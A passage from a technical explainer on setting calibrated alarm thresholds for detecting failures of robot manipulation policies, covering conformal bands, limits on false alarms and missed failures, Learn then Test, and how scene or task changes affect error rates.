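Recording more successful runs keeps the false alarm rate from going far over the limit, though it doesn't make going over less likely. With 10 successful runs, one calibration in five gives a false alarm rate above 15 percent, compared with almost none with 500 runs.

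An operator who wants more confidence that a particular alarm's false-alarm rate is at most 10 percent can set the threshold at a higher peak. If the threshold is the 49th of 50 peaks instead of the 46th, the actual rate exceeds 10 percent in only about 3 percent of calibrations. The average false-alarm rate falls to 3.9 percent, but the alarm misses more failures.

### A threshold that follows the task

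A constant threshold has to be higher than the peak scores of most successful attempts. If the score normally rises during a task, this makes the threshold far too high for the early steps. One *SAFE* detector is an extreme case because it adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step. With a constant threshold of 40, it cannot raise an alarm before step 41, even if the robot drops the object at step 5.

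Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use it in a detector called FAIL-Detect, and *SAFE* adopts their version. They divide the calibration successes into two groups. The first group provides the average score at each step, μ(t), and a scale s(t), which can be larger at steps where successful attempts differ more from one another. For each attempt in the second group, they compute the largest scaled deviation above the average:

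D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).

They then take a high quantile of these deviations, h, and set the threshold to

μ(t) + h × s(t).

Each attempt in the second group now has a single number, D, so the rank argument applies as before. A new success goes above the curve at some step only if its D is larger than h. If h is the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the m deviations, this happens with probability at most α. The band needs only an upper edge because low scores should not raise an alarm.

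Suppose the average score of successful attempts is 2 at step 10 and 8 at step 50, the scale is 1 throughout, and h is 1.5. The threshold is then 3.5 at step 10 and 9.5 at step 50. A score of 5 at step 10 raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 9.5.

The band requires more recordings than a constant threshold because it uses one group of successes to set its average and another to set its width, and only the second group counts towards the false alarm limit. Ten successes divided evenly leave five for the width, and the lowest limit five can support is 1/6. In simulation, Xu and colleagues mostly used 224 to 296 successes for the average and 523 to 693 for the width. For towel folding on a real robot, they had only 7 and 23.

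STAC, Agia's check on the consistency of successive plans, adds up its scores over the attempt and compares the total with a constant threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced this threshold with a band in simulation, and the alarms came earlier in all eight test settings. On a task in which an arm places a square nut on a rod, the average alarm came after 119 steps with the band, compared with 352 with the constant threshold. Successful attempts at this task took 151 steps on average.

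Accuracy improved in only five of the eight. Xu and colleagues weighted it so that the detection rate counts more when failures are rarer. It doubled from 0.38 to 0.76 on the nut task, but fell from 0.72 to 0.46 when two arms passed a hammer between them and the researchers moved a camera during the attempt. The band fixes the delay caused by a rising score, but it can't make up for a score that doesn't distinguish failures from successes well.

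### Attempts of uneven length

A time-varying threshold compares the score at step 40 of a new attempt with the scores at step 40 of the recorded ones. That makes sense if the robot always does the same things at about the same time. A robot that grasps the object only on its second try may still succeed, but as Römer and colleagues point out, it is behind schedule from then on, and the threshold compares its scores with those from a later stage of the task.

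Successful attempts also end at different times, so researchers commonly extend each shorter recording by repeating its last score before they compute the band. Rao and colleagues object to this for long tasks because a failing robot often continues until the time limit. Many failing attempts therefore spend much of their time beyond the length of the longest calibration success, where the band is based entirely on repeated scores.

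Seligmann and colleagues therefore kept a constant threshold. Attempts at one of their six real tasks, which involves a drawer, vary greatly in length, so they considered time-dependent thresholds inapplicable to it. Their two scores also suit a constant threshold better than a running total does. One measures how far the current internal features are from the training data. The other measures how much the robot's new plan differs from the previous one, and gives most weight to recent steps.

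Rao and colleagues also use a constant threshold, but apply it to a sum that can fall again. If z is the current score, μ₀ its usual level in successes and c a small allowance, the sum S changes at each step to

max(0, S + z − μ₀ − c).

The sum S soon falls back after a brief spike in the score, but it keeps growing if the increase lasts. In one of their tests on a two-armed robot, an operator covered the left wrist camera, and the left arm's score rose from about 0.057 to an average of 0.095. With a hypothetical allowance of 0.01, S would grow by 0.028 at each step and cross a threshold of 0.1 at the fourth step. In the actual test, the left arm's sum crossed its threshold 1.2 seconds after the operator covered the camera. Calibration works as before, using the highest value of S in each successful attempt as that attempt's peak.

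*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) considers two further ways to align attempts. One varies the threshold with the share of the attempt that has passed, and the other divides the attempt into a few stages, each with its own threshold. Both allow for slow and fast attempts. In live use, however, nobody knows how long an attempt will take, so the robot has to measure progress against something known in advance, such as the time limit.

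### What stricter thresholds cost in missed failures

The comparison described earlier, in which Römer and colleagues tested three thresholds and two ways of combining scores, shows the downside of the guarantee. These results are for alarms that require both of the detector's scores to cross their thresholds. The alarm time is a share of the maximum attempt length, averaged over detected failures.

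| Threshold | Limits false alarms over the whole attempt? | Detection rate | Share of successes left alone | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile for each step | No | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Conformal band | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Conformal constant | Yes | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The first and simplest threshold is set separately for each step, at the value that, say, 90 percent of the calibration successes stay below. It catches the most failures and catches them earliest, but because 10 percent of successes can cross it at each step, many more than 10 percent can cross it at some point in the attempt. The band and the constant threshold avoid this by using each attempt's largest deviation or highest score, which makes them higher and slower to react. Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

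An alarm that sounds only when both scores cross their thresholds preserves the false-alarm limit, because it cannot produce more false alarms than the first score alone. If either score alone can trigger the alarm, the two false-alarm rates can add up, so two limits of 5 percent guarantee only that the total is at most 10 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, a designer could set each limit at 2.5 percent, but that requires at least 39 calibration successes.

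In the tests, the "either" rule interrupted most successes with each of the three thresholds. Even the most cautious combination, both scores with a constant threshold, flagged 13 percent of successes. All these rates exceed the limits of 1 to 10 percent. Römer and colleagues mainly attribute this to the fact that many test attempts, unlike the calibration attempts, took place in deliberately altered scenes, so exchangeability did not hold. They suspect that the small calibration sets and the reuse of training data also contributed.

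Seligmann and colleagues use the "either" rule with two limits of 5 percent, so their combined alarm should flag at most 10 percent of successes on average. On the drawer task with one of the two policies, it flagged 33 percent. Altered scenes can't explain the excess, because they drew their calibration successes at random from the test attempts. A calibration set of 20 successes can produce a poor threshold by chance, but a rate this high should be rare.

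Averages over tasks also hide large differences between them. When the detector of Römer and colleagues required both scores to raise an alarm and used separate quantiles, it caught every failure of a robot pushing a chair and flagged 7 percent of successes. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, it caught 98 percent of failures but flagged 56 percent of successes.

Smoothing the scores also changes the trade-off. Römer and colleagues compared their sliding window of recent steps with single-step scores, and also tested adding up the scores from all steps since the start, as STAC does. Adding up all steps sometimes improved accuracy but made the alarms much later. The total grew large mainly because failing attempts last longer, which a simple timer would also detect.

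The best window depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Römer and colleagues suggest a long window for a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm and a person has to check every alarm, and a short one for surgical assistance. For their main results, they chose the window and type of threshold that scored best across the test tasks, both for their own detector and for its competitors. A user who has to choose before seeing the results should expect somewhat worse performance. The operator also has to smooth the calibration scores in the same way as the new scores, or ranking the new scores against them is meaningless.

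No single α is best for every task. Xu and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.20 for one of their scores. On the nut task, weighted accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.76 as a larger α allowed more false alarms. On the hammer task with the moved camera, it fell from 0.90 to 0.79. They recommend a small α where false alarms do a lot of harm and a larger one where they do little.

### Detection rates of calibrated alarms

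Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for triggering a failure alarm, none of which needs failed attempts for training. Their own score, logpZO, uses a model that learns to convert camera and robot data from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. The score is the squared size of the resulting noise values, which are unusually large for unfamiliar data. The simulated tests covered four tasks, with up to 2,000 attempts per setting. In the real-world tests, two robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, with 20 or 50 attempts per setting.

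The best score in each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robots. These averages are optimistic because the best score for each setting was chosen after the test. If 10 percent of successes raise an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 75 percent means that the alarm catches 60 percent of failures. The logpZO score was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 12 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 10 of 12 on the robots. Its alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as a nut slipping out of the gripper.

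A separate detector for each task is impractical for a robot that follows arbitrary written instructions, so the *SAFE* detector learns from successes and failures on several tasks at once. Training requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded, but not when a mistake occurred. One version of the detector uses a running total, and another uses a small network with a memory to produce a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is a conformal band based on successful attempts at familiar tasks.

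In simulation, the researchers held back some tasks, such as 3 of 10 long household-style tasks. The two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. The best competing method reached 0.74 on new tasks, and logpZO fell from 0.80 to 0.71. These figures measure how well the score ranks attempts but don't test the threshold, whose limit on false alarms covers only the familiar tasks.

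Rao and colleagues obtained a score without training a detector. Many recent policies use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a planned movement in several small steps. The path from the random numbers to the movement is nearly straight when only one movement is plausible, but it bends when several are plausible or the scene is unfamiliar. The score is the total change in the path's velocity divided by its average speed. The policy already calculates these velocities, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

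The real-robot test used a two-armed robot that sorted medical supplies, with 54 successful and 48 failed attempts. With the threshold set for a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the score detected 94 percent of failures, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten repeats. In eight simulated settings with 50 calibration successes each, the detection rate ranged from 40 to 87 percent. The real robot had only 8 calibration successes, so its actual false-alarm rate could easily have been well above the target. If the threshold is the largest of 8 peaks, the actual rate is above 20 percent in one calibration out of six.

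In simulation, the alarms came 17 to 34 planning steps before the failed attempts ended, saving 46 to 65 percent of the maximum length compared with waiting for the time limit. Some alarms came after the mistake. In one example, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at around the 21st planning step, and the alarm sounded several steps later.

Rao and colleagues examined the false alarms and found many attempts in which the robot had dropped an object or stalled for a while and then recovered. The evaluation counts these as false alarms because the attempt succeeded, but an operator might have wanted to know about the drop or stall.

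In the same real-robot test, *SAFE* caught only 38 percent of failures, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Rao and colleagues had trained it on three successes and three failures, which they considered a realistic budget. STAC also caught 38 percent. In one simulated setting, STAC's rate fell to 6 percent because the policy finished each plan before making a new one, which left no overlapping steps for STAC to compare.

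Liu and colleagues retested several detectors on the same ten simulated tasks with two policies and averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 5 to 25 percent. Their own detector evaluates the current camera image and predicts how risky the scene will be after the planned movement. In the table, alarm time is a fraction of the attempt, and a missed failure counts as 1.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA policy | Alarm time | Balanced accuracy, π₀ policy | Alarm time |
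|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (logpZO) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| *SAFE* (running total) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Römer and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The four detectors are almost equally accurate with the π₀ policy, but with OpenVLA their accuracy ranges from barely better than chance to 0.81, and the most accurate one raises its alarms very late. A detector's results with one policy therefore don't reliably predict its performance with another, even on the same tasks.

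### No limit on missed failures

All these thresholds come from successful attempts, so the guarantee covers only those. A detector that ignores the robot and draws a random score for each attempt would satisfy it. Calibrated on 50 successes, that detector would flag an average of 9.8 percent of both successes and failures. An alarm that never sounds would also satisfy any limit on false alarms. The number of failures a calibrated alarm catches depends on how often failures score higher than successes, and the calibration set can't show this because it contains no failures.

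Some failures produce no unusual scores. In one simulated attempt described by Rao and colleagues, the robot was supposed to turn off a stove burner but turned on a different one. The policy had misinterpreted the instruction and confidently planned the wrong movement, so the score stayed low. Seligmann and colleagues expect their detector to miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

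Recording more successes brings the false-alarm rate closer to its target but does not help with such cases, because it does not control the miss rate, which still depends on the score. To limit missed failures, the operator also has to calibrate on recorded failures.

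## Thresholds that limit missed failures as well

To limit missed failures, an operator can apply the conformal calculation to the peak scores of failed attempts. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of failures that pass without an alarm. With n recorded failures, the threshold is the k-th lowest of their peak scores, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down.

With 50 failures and a limit of 10 percent, 0.1 × 51 is 5.1, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest peak, and the alarm sounds at any score that reaches it. The alarm misses a new failure only if that failure's peak is below the threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of the 51 peaks. By the same ranking argument as for successes, the probability of this is 5/51, or 9.8 percent.

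This calculation doesn't use the successes, so it doesn't limit false alarms. A strict miss limit sets the threshold at the peak score of one of the least conspicuous failures, and many successes may score higher. In camera-based fire detection, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) found that tightening the miss limit from 5 to 1 percent raised the false-alarm rate from 1.2–3.0 percent to 6.7–21.9 percent.

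### Warnings for drivers and grasping robots

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* as a general method for robot warning systems. They tested it as a driver-warning system on recorded traffic, using a model to predict where nearby road users would go. The score was the predicted distance to the closest road user, with more weight on those in the car's path. A situation counted as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a set value. They calibrated the warning distance on about 50 to 70 unsafe situations. Because trajectories within a traffic scene resemble each other, they took only one from each scene.

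Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the guaranteed bound, and on one of the two datasets far fewer than 1 percent of safe situations triggered a warning. In the harder grasping test, a network estimated the probability that a gripper would pick up an object, using a dataset of synthetic objects. With a miss limit of 5 percent, Luo and colleagues measured a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 11 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the miss rate was 10 percent and the false-alarm rate was 4 percent.

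A limit of ε on missed failures requires at least 1/ε − 1 recorded failures, the same number as for a false-alarm limit, so a 5 percent limit requires 19. Luo and colleagues recommend about one and a half times the minimum, or roughly 30 in this case, to keep false alarms low. They prove that with fewer failures than the minimum, no method based only on ranking the scores can have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of recorded failures. With 9 failures and a 5 percent limit, the lowest possible rate is 50 percent. An operator could reach that rate by setting the threshold at the lowest of the nine peaks and also stopping a random half of all attempts. The threshold alone would miss 10 percent of failures on average.

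Because the threshold depends only on failures, it doesn't matter how common they are in the recordings. So an operator can collect failures on purpose, as long as they are the same kind that will occur when the alarm is in use.

### Testing both limits on the same threshold

The two conformal calculations can conflict. Suppose the miss limit requires a threshold of at most 0.42, the fifth-lowest peak of the 50 failures, and the false-alarm limit requires at least 0.55, the 46th-lowest peak of 50 successes. No threshold satisfies both. Each calculation also limits only the error averaged over all possible calibration sets. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a simple simulated problem, where conformal predictors met a 5 percent limit on average but many individual predictors did not.

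Farid and colleagues instead trained failure predictors with bounds on both missed failures and false alarms that hold with high probability. They needed separate bounds because, in their example, the predictor with the fewest errors overall never gave a warning if at least 87.5 percent of attempts succeeded. Their method takes a lot of data. They used 20,000 simulated obstacle courses for a drone, half to prepare the predictor and half to tighten the bounds. In 30 real flights, the predictors caught all 11 failures and raised 3 false alarms.

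*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives similar high-probability limits for an existing detector and needs far fewer recordings. Applying it to an alarm with two limits takes five steps.

1. List the candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, count the missed failures and the false alarms in the calibration set.
3. For each of the two limits, compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. Keep the larger of the two p-values.
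4. Accept the candidates whose p-value is below a cut-off that allows for the number of tests.
5. Use any accepted threshold. If there is none, abstain, which means reporting that the recordings do not support the limits.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 failures and 100 successes, both limits are 20 percent, and the operator wants 90 percent confidence. The counts below are hypothetical.

| Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms | p-value for misses | p-value for false alarms | Larger p-value |
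|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 22 | under 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 14 | under 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 6 | 0.19 | under 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 3 | 0.91 | under 0.001 | 0.91 |

An operator who had tested only the threshold of 0.4 could accept it, because 0.080 is below 0.10. But testing five candidates gives the operator five chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. The cut-off becomes 0.10/5 = 0.02, and only the threshold of 0.5 passes. The threshold of 0.6 fails even though both its error counts are below 20 in 100, because 16 misses could easily occur if the true miss rate were 20 percent.

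Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict with hundreds of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by testing candidates in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data. Each test uses the full cut-off of 0.10, and the procedure stops at the first candidate that fails. If it starts at 0.5 and moves down, it accepts 0.5 and 0.4 and stops at 0.3, but if it starts at 0.3, it accepts nothing.

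With two limits, the starting point is hard to choose, because low thresholds cause too many false alarms and high ones miss too many failures. Any acceptable thresholds lie in between. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points and split the permitted error probability among them.

At 90 percent confidence, at most one calibration in ten accepts even one threshold that breaks either limit. Because this guarantee covers all the accepted thresholds together, the operator can use the same recordings again to choose the accepted threshold that detects the most failures.

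### Counting late alarms as misses

Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn then Test to calibrate VLA-TuG, the detector in the mushroom demonstration, with one limit on false alarms and another on misses. An alarm after the failure onset counts as a miss because it comes too late to trigger a correction. If late alarms counted as detections, a timer could also easily satisfy the limit on misses if failing robots usually keep going until the time limit.

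This rule requires an onset for every failed attempt. Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini model find it on video, for about one cent per failure. If there is no single mistake, the onset is the moment a person would take over. If the robot is just too slow, the onset is the end of the attempt. Moving every onset one or two seconds later did not change VLA-TuG's rank among the detectors in the largest simulated test, but on the real robot a one-second shift put *SAFE* ahead of it.

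They also trained the detector to recognise the run-up to a failure. In failed attempts, they labelled every step up to the onset as failing and left out the later steps, which show the aftermath. In the largest simulated test, three other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by an average of 24 to 50 percent.

The recordings came from two vision-language-action models, π₀.₅ and GR00T-N1.7. Each made 500 simulated attempts at a set of ten tasks, and GR00T made another 2,180 at 218 more varied tasks from the LIBERO-X benchmark. On a real robot arm, GR00T made 399 attempts at eight tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer, and failed 254 times.

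Podolinsky and colleagues measured the early detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. On LIBERO-X, the detector VLA-TuG scored 67 to 68 percent on tasks it had trained on and 39 to 47 percent on new ones. On the real robot, it scored 48 percent on familiar tasks and 26 percent on new ones. Flagging attempts at random from the start would score 20 percent, so VLA-TuG was only slightly better than chance on new real-world tasks.

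### Results on familiar tasks

The researchers tested the two limits only on LIBERO-X, in 14 runs that each held back different attempts or tasks. They held back individual tasks in three runs, new combinations of familiar elements in three, and a whole skill, such as pushing buttons, in eight. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. The real robot had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, too few to certify useful limits.

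They tested 181 candidate thresholds from 40 starting points at 90 percent confidence, so a threshold needed a p-value of at most 0.10/40 = 0.0025. With a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, that requires at least 57 successes with no false alarms, and even 90 successes allow only one. VLA-TuG abstained in all 14 runs at that limit. For limits of 15 to 50 percent, it abstained in 4 to 7 runs.

| False-alarm limit | Required early detection rate | Runs with an accepted threshold | Average false-alarm rate, familiar tasks | False-alarm limit held on new tasks | Detection requirement held on new tasks |
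|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 86% of runs | 71% of runs |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 40% | 90% |

On new attempts at familiar tasks, both limits held in every run with an accepted threshold. But the detection requirements are low. With a false-alarm limit of 20 percent, the certificate guarantees only that the alarm will catch at least 35 percent of failures in time. The alarm actually caught 58 percent on average.

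Podolinsky and colleagues set each detection requirement at the highest level that could be certified in at least half of the runs. A stricter requirement would therefore have produced more abstentions. An operator who needed to catch 90 percent of failures in time would have got no threshold from these recordings unless the false-alarm limit was extremely loose.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the same detector with the conformal constant threshold ("max-conformal") and the conformal band ("functional conformal") from the previous section. The results below are for a false-alarm limit of 20 percent. The Learn then Test results cover only its seven certified runs.

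| | Learn then Test | Max-conformal | Functional conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Limit held on familiar tasks | 100% of runs | 57% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate, familiar tasks | 10.4% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Early detection rate, familiar tasks | 58% | 73% | 54% |
| Limit held on new tasks | 71% of runs | 21% | 21% |
| False-alarm rate, new tasks | 15.5% | 37.2% | 30.7% |
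| Early detection rate, new tasks | 37% | 62% | 47% |

Max-conformal limits only the average rate, so individual runs can exceed the limit even when it works correctly. On familiar tasks, 43 percent of runs exceeded it, and the average rate was 19.2 percent.

Learn then Test stayed within the false-alarm limit more often mainly because it used stricter thresholds. An operator can get much the same effect by setting a lower false-alarm limit for max-conformal. With a limit of 10 percent, max-conformal had a false-alarm rate of 9.3 percent and an early detection rate of 53 percent on familiar tasks, close to Learn then Test's results with a limit of 20 percent. However, max-conformal gives no assurance about detection and does not indicate when the detector is too weak. Learn then Test does both, and its two limits also give a lower bound on precision if the operator knows the failure rate.

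### Results on new tasks

The guarantee does not cover tasks missing from the calibration set, because their attempts are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. On new tasks, 40 to 86 percent of the certified runs met the false-alarm limit, and 57 to 90 percent met the detection requirement. With a false-alarm limit of 20 percent, five of the seven certified runs met the limit on new tasks and four met the detection requirement, so between two and four runs met both.

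For the same range of limits, max-conformal kept false alarms within the limit in 0 to 21 percent of runs, and functional conformal did so in 0 to 29 percent. Again, much of the difference comes from the stricter thresholds. With a 10 percent limit, max-conformal had a false-alarm rate of 15.6 percent on new tasks, almost the same as the 15.5 percent that Learn then Test had with a 20 percent limit. A strict threshold leaves some room for scores to rise on unfamiliar tasks, but the operator can't tell in advance whether that room is enough.

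These percentages are also less certain than 14 runs might suggest, because the runs contain only ten different sets of new tasks. The three runs that held back individual tasks shared one set, and the three that held back new combinations shared another.

### How many failures a limit requires

The number of failures needed to certify a miss limit is easiest to calculate for a single threshold, chosen before the test. If the alarm really missed 10 percent of failures, it would catch n failures in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 10 percent at n = 22, so an operator who sees 22 failures and no misses can be 90 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 10 percent. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the general minimum as

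n = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where δ is the accepted probability of being wrong, here 0.10. The table also shows how many attempts a robot with a failure rate of 2 percent must make, on average, to produce that many failures.

| Miss limit | Failures needed with no miss | Attempts | Failures needed with one miss | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1,100 | 38 | 1,900 |
| 5% | 45 | 2,250 | 77 | 3,850 |
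| 1% | 230 | 11,500 | 388 | 19,400 |

At one minute per attempt, 11,500 attempts take eight days of continuous work, and the alarm must not stop the robot during that time. If a failure can break something, the test may do more damage than the missed failures it is meant to prevent.

The operator should also plan for more than the minimum number of failures. An alarm with a true miss rate of 5 percent meets a 10 percent limit, but it has only a 32 percent chance of catching 22 failures in a row. If the test uses 38 failures and permits one miss, the alarm's chance of passing rises to 43 percent.

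Testing many thresholds on the same recordings further increases the number of failures needed. With the cut-off of 0.0025 used for VLA-TuG, a 10 percent miss limit requires at least 57 failures, or 2,850 attempts at a 2 percent failure rate. An operator with few failures may do better to choose the threshold using other recordings and test it on all the remaining failures.

The conformal limit needs fewer failures, 9 for a 10 percent limit and 99 for 1 percent, because it controls only the average miss rate over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues calculate that a high-confidence limit requires at least log(1/δ)/(2ε²) failures, which is about 115 for a 10 percent limit and 11,500 for 1 percent. But they used a general inequality that is loose when misses are rare, and the exact calculation gives the smaller numbers in the table.

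### Provoked failures as a substitute

Collecting failures from a robot that fails in 2 percent of attempts is slow, so researchers may want to provoke them. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested a detector on 90 spontaneous failures and 230 provoked ones. They provoked failures by opening the gripper, pushing the needle or ring out of it, holding tissue in place or moving it during the task, and covering the camera images with simulated blood. Using the wrist camera, their detector caught 95.6 percent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent.

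A combined figure like this can hide a lower detection rate for natural failures. If the figure counts all 320 failures equally, the detector missed 14 of them. If all 14 were natural, the detector caught only 84 percent of the natural failures.

The problem is more serious if an operator uses such a mixture to set the threshold. The miss limit then applies to the mixture, in which only 28 percent of failures are natural. If the alarm catches every provoked failure and misses 10 percent of the total, it misses 36 percent of the natural ones. This could plausibly happen because a forced gripper opening or a blocked camera causes an abrupt change, whereas a policy that misinterprets its instruction can fail smoothly, with low scores throughout. Provoked failures can replace natural ones in calibration only if their peak scores have the same distribution, or if they are harder to detect.

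Making the task harder and waiting for the policy to fail on its own is probably safer than forcing a particular mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues did this in one of their simulated tests, blocking part of the camera's view in half of the attempts because the policies otherwise failed too rarely. The failures then come from the policy's own decisions, but the mix of failures can still differ from the one at the workplace. In their LIBERO-X recordings, 37 percent of failures involved the wrong object and 9 percent a failed grasp. For the same type of policy on the real robot, the figures were 1 percent and 57 percent. A threshold calibrated on the simulated mix could have a very different miss rate on the real one.

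An operator can check a substitute by comparing its peak scores with those of the recorded natural failures. With only a handful of natural failures, this comparison will reveal only large differences. Artificial failures are less risky as training data, because a separate test can show whether they helped. *FailureGen* (2026) takes this approach with a detector of missed pickups, slips and dropped handovers. The researchers generated 75 synthetic failure clips from real training recordings, added them to the training data, and tested the detector on a separate session with a real robot.

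## Calibrated thresholds when tasks, scenes or robots change

The conformal limit on false alarms holds because the peak score of a new success is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration peaks. This is no longer true if new successes tend to score higher or lower than the recorded ones, which can happen when the lighting, the objects, the wording of the instruction or the policy version changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operators' behaviour to these causes. A change in the failure rate alone does not break the limit, because the limit concerns only successes.

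VLA-TuG's certified thresholds often failed to keep within their limits on new tasks. The alarm in *MOON* had a limit of 10 percent but interrupted 13.0 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

Suppose the peak scores of successful attempts are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and those of failed attempts are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 60. With many calibration successes, a false-alarm limit of 10 percent puts the threshold at 52.8. The table shows what happens if a scene change shifts all scores but the threshold stays the same.

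| Shift in all scores | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 39% | 4% |
| +5 | 22% | 11% |
| None | 10% | 24% |
| −5 | 4% | 41% |
| −10 | 1% | 61% |

A rise of 5 points, half a standard deviation, more than doubles the false alarms. The proportional increase is larger when the limit is stricter. With a limit of 1 percent, a rise of 10 points would increase the false-alarm rate ninefold, to 9 percent.

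A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. If all scores fall by 10 points, the alarm misses 61 percent of failures instead of 24, but the operator sees fewer alarms and may conclude that the robot has improved. Checking the false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem, because the rate stays within its limit.

In this example, the scores of successes and failures shift together, so moving the threshold by the same amount would restore both error rates. Some changes also mix up the order of the scores, and then no threshold can restore both. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms running four vision-language-action models. They switched to another task or policy version without signalling the switch to the detector. When they compared failures only with successes at the same task, the average AUROC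 fell from 0.62 before the switch to 0.54 after it, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Calibrating on deliberately altered scenes

A designer who expects certain changes can introduce them before the robot goes into service. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with the *SAFE* detector in *SAFECAST*. They added objects to the scene, or had ChatGPT reword each instruction in three ways without changing the object, action or goal. The policy then repeated the task under the altered conditions, so each recording shows what the robot actually did under them. For the training set, they discarded attempts whose gripper path nearly matched one they already had.

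They added the altered attempts to the detector's training data, to its calibration set, or to both. Adding them to the training data can improve the score, while adding them to the calibration set only moves the time-varying threshold.

The simulated tests ran the policies π₀ and OpenVLA for 2,406 attempts each on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters familiar tasks. On a real arm, π₀ and a variant, π₀-FAST, picked up and placed objects in tests with clutter, new objects, different lighting and changed starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, averaged over 30 repeats at a nominal false-alarm limit of 10 percent.

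| Policy and setting | Alarm that always sounds | *SAFE* | Altered attempts in training | Altered attempts in calibration | Altered attempts in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

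Altered training data helped in all four settings, but altered calibration data clearly helped only for π₀ in simulation. On the real arm, altered calibration data made almost no difference alone and lowered F1 when the training data already included altered attempts. This is probably because successes in altered scenes have higher scores, which raise the threshold, so the alarm catches fewer failures. Missing more failures may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms, but Rajaprakash and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate at each threshold, so it is unclear whether the altered calibration set brought the rate back to 10 percent.

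For π₀ on the real arm, an alarm that always sounded had a higher F1 than any version of the detector. Constant alarms score well here because about 58 percent of the attempts failed and F1 doesn't count successes that correctly raise no alarm. Still, the original detector's F1 of 0.17 implies that it caught only about a tenth of the failures, and an F1 of 0.30 implies about a fifth.

Across limits from 10 to 90 percent, the full method raised average F1 from 0.71 to 0.75 for π₀ in simulation and from 0.86 to 0.87 for OpenVLA. But it could reduce F1 at the strictest limits. For OpenVLA at a limit of 2 percent, it lowered F1 by 0.07, and altered calibration alone lowered it by 0.11.

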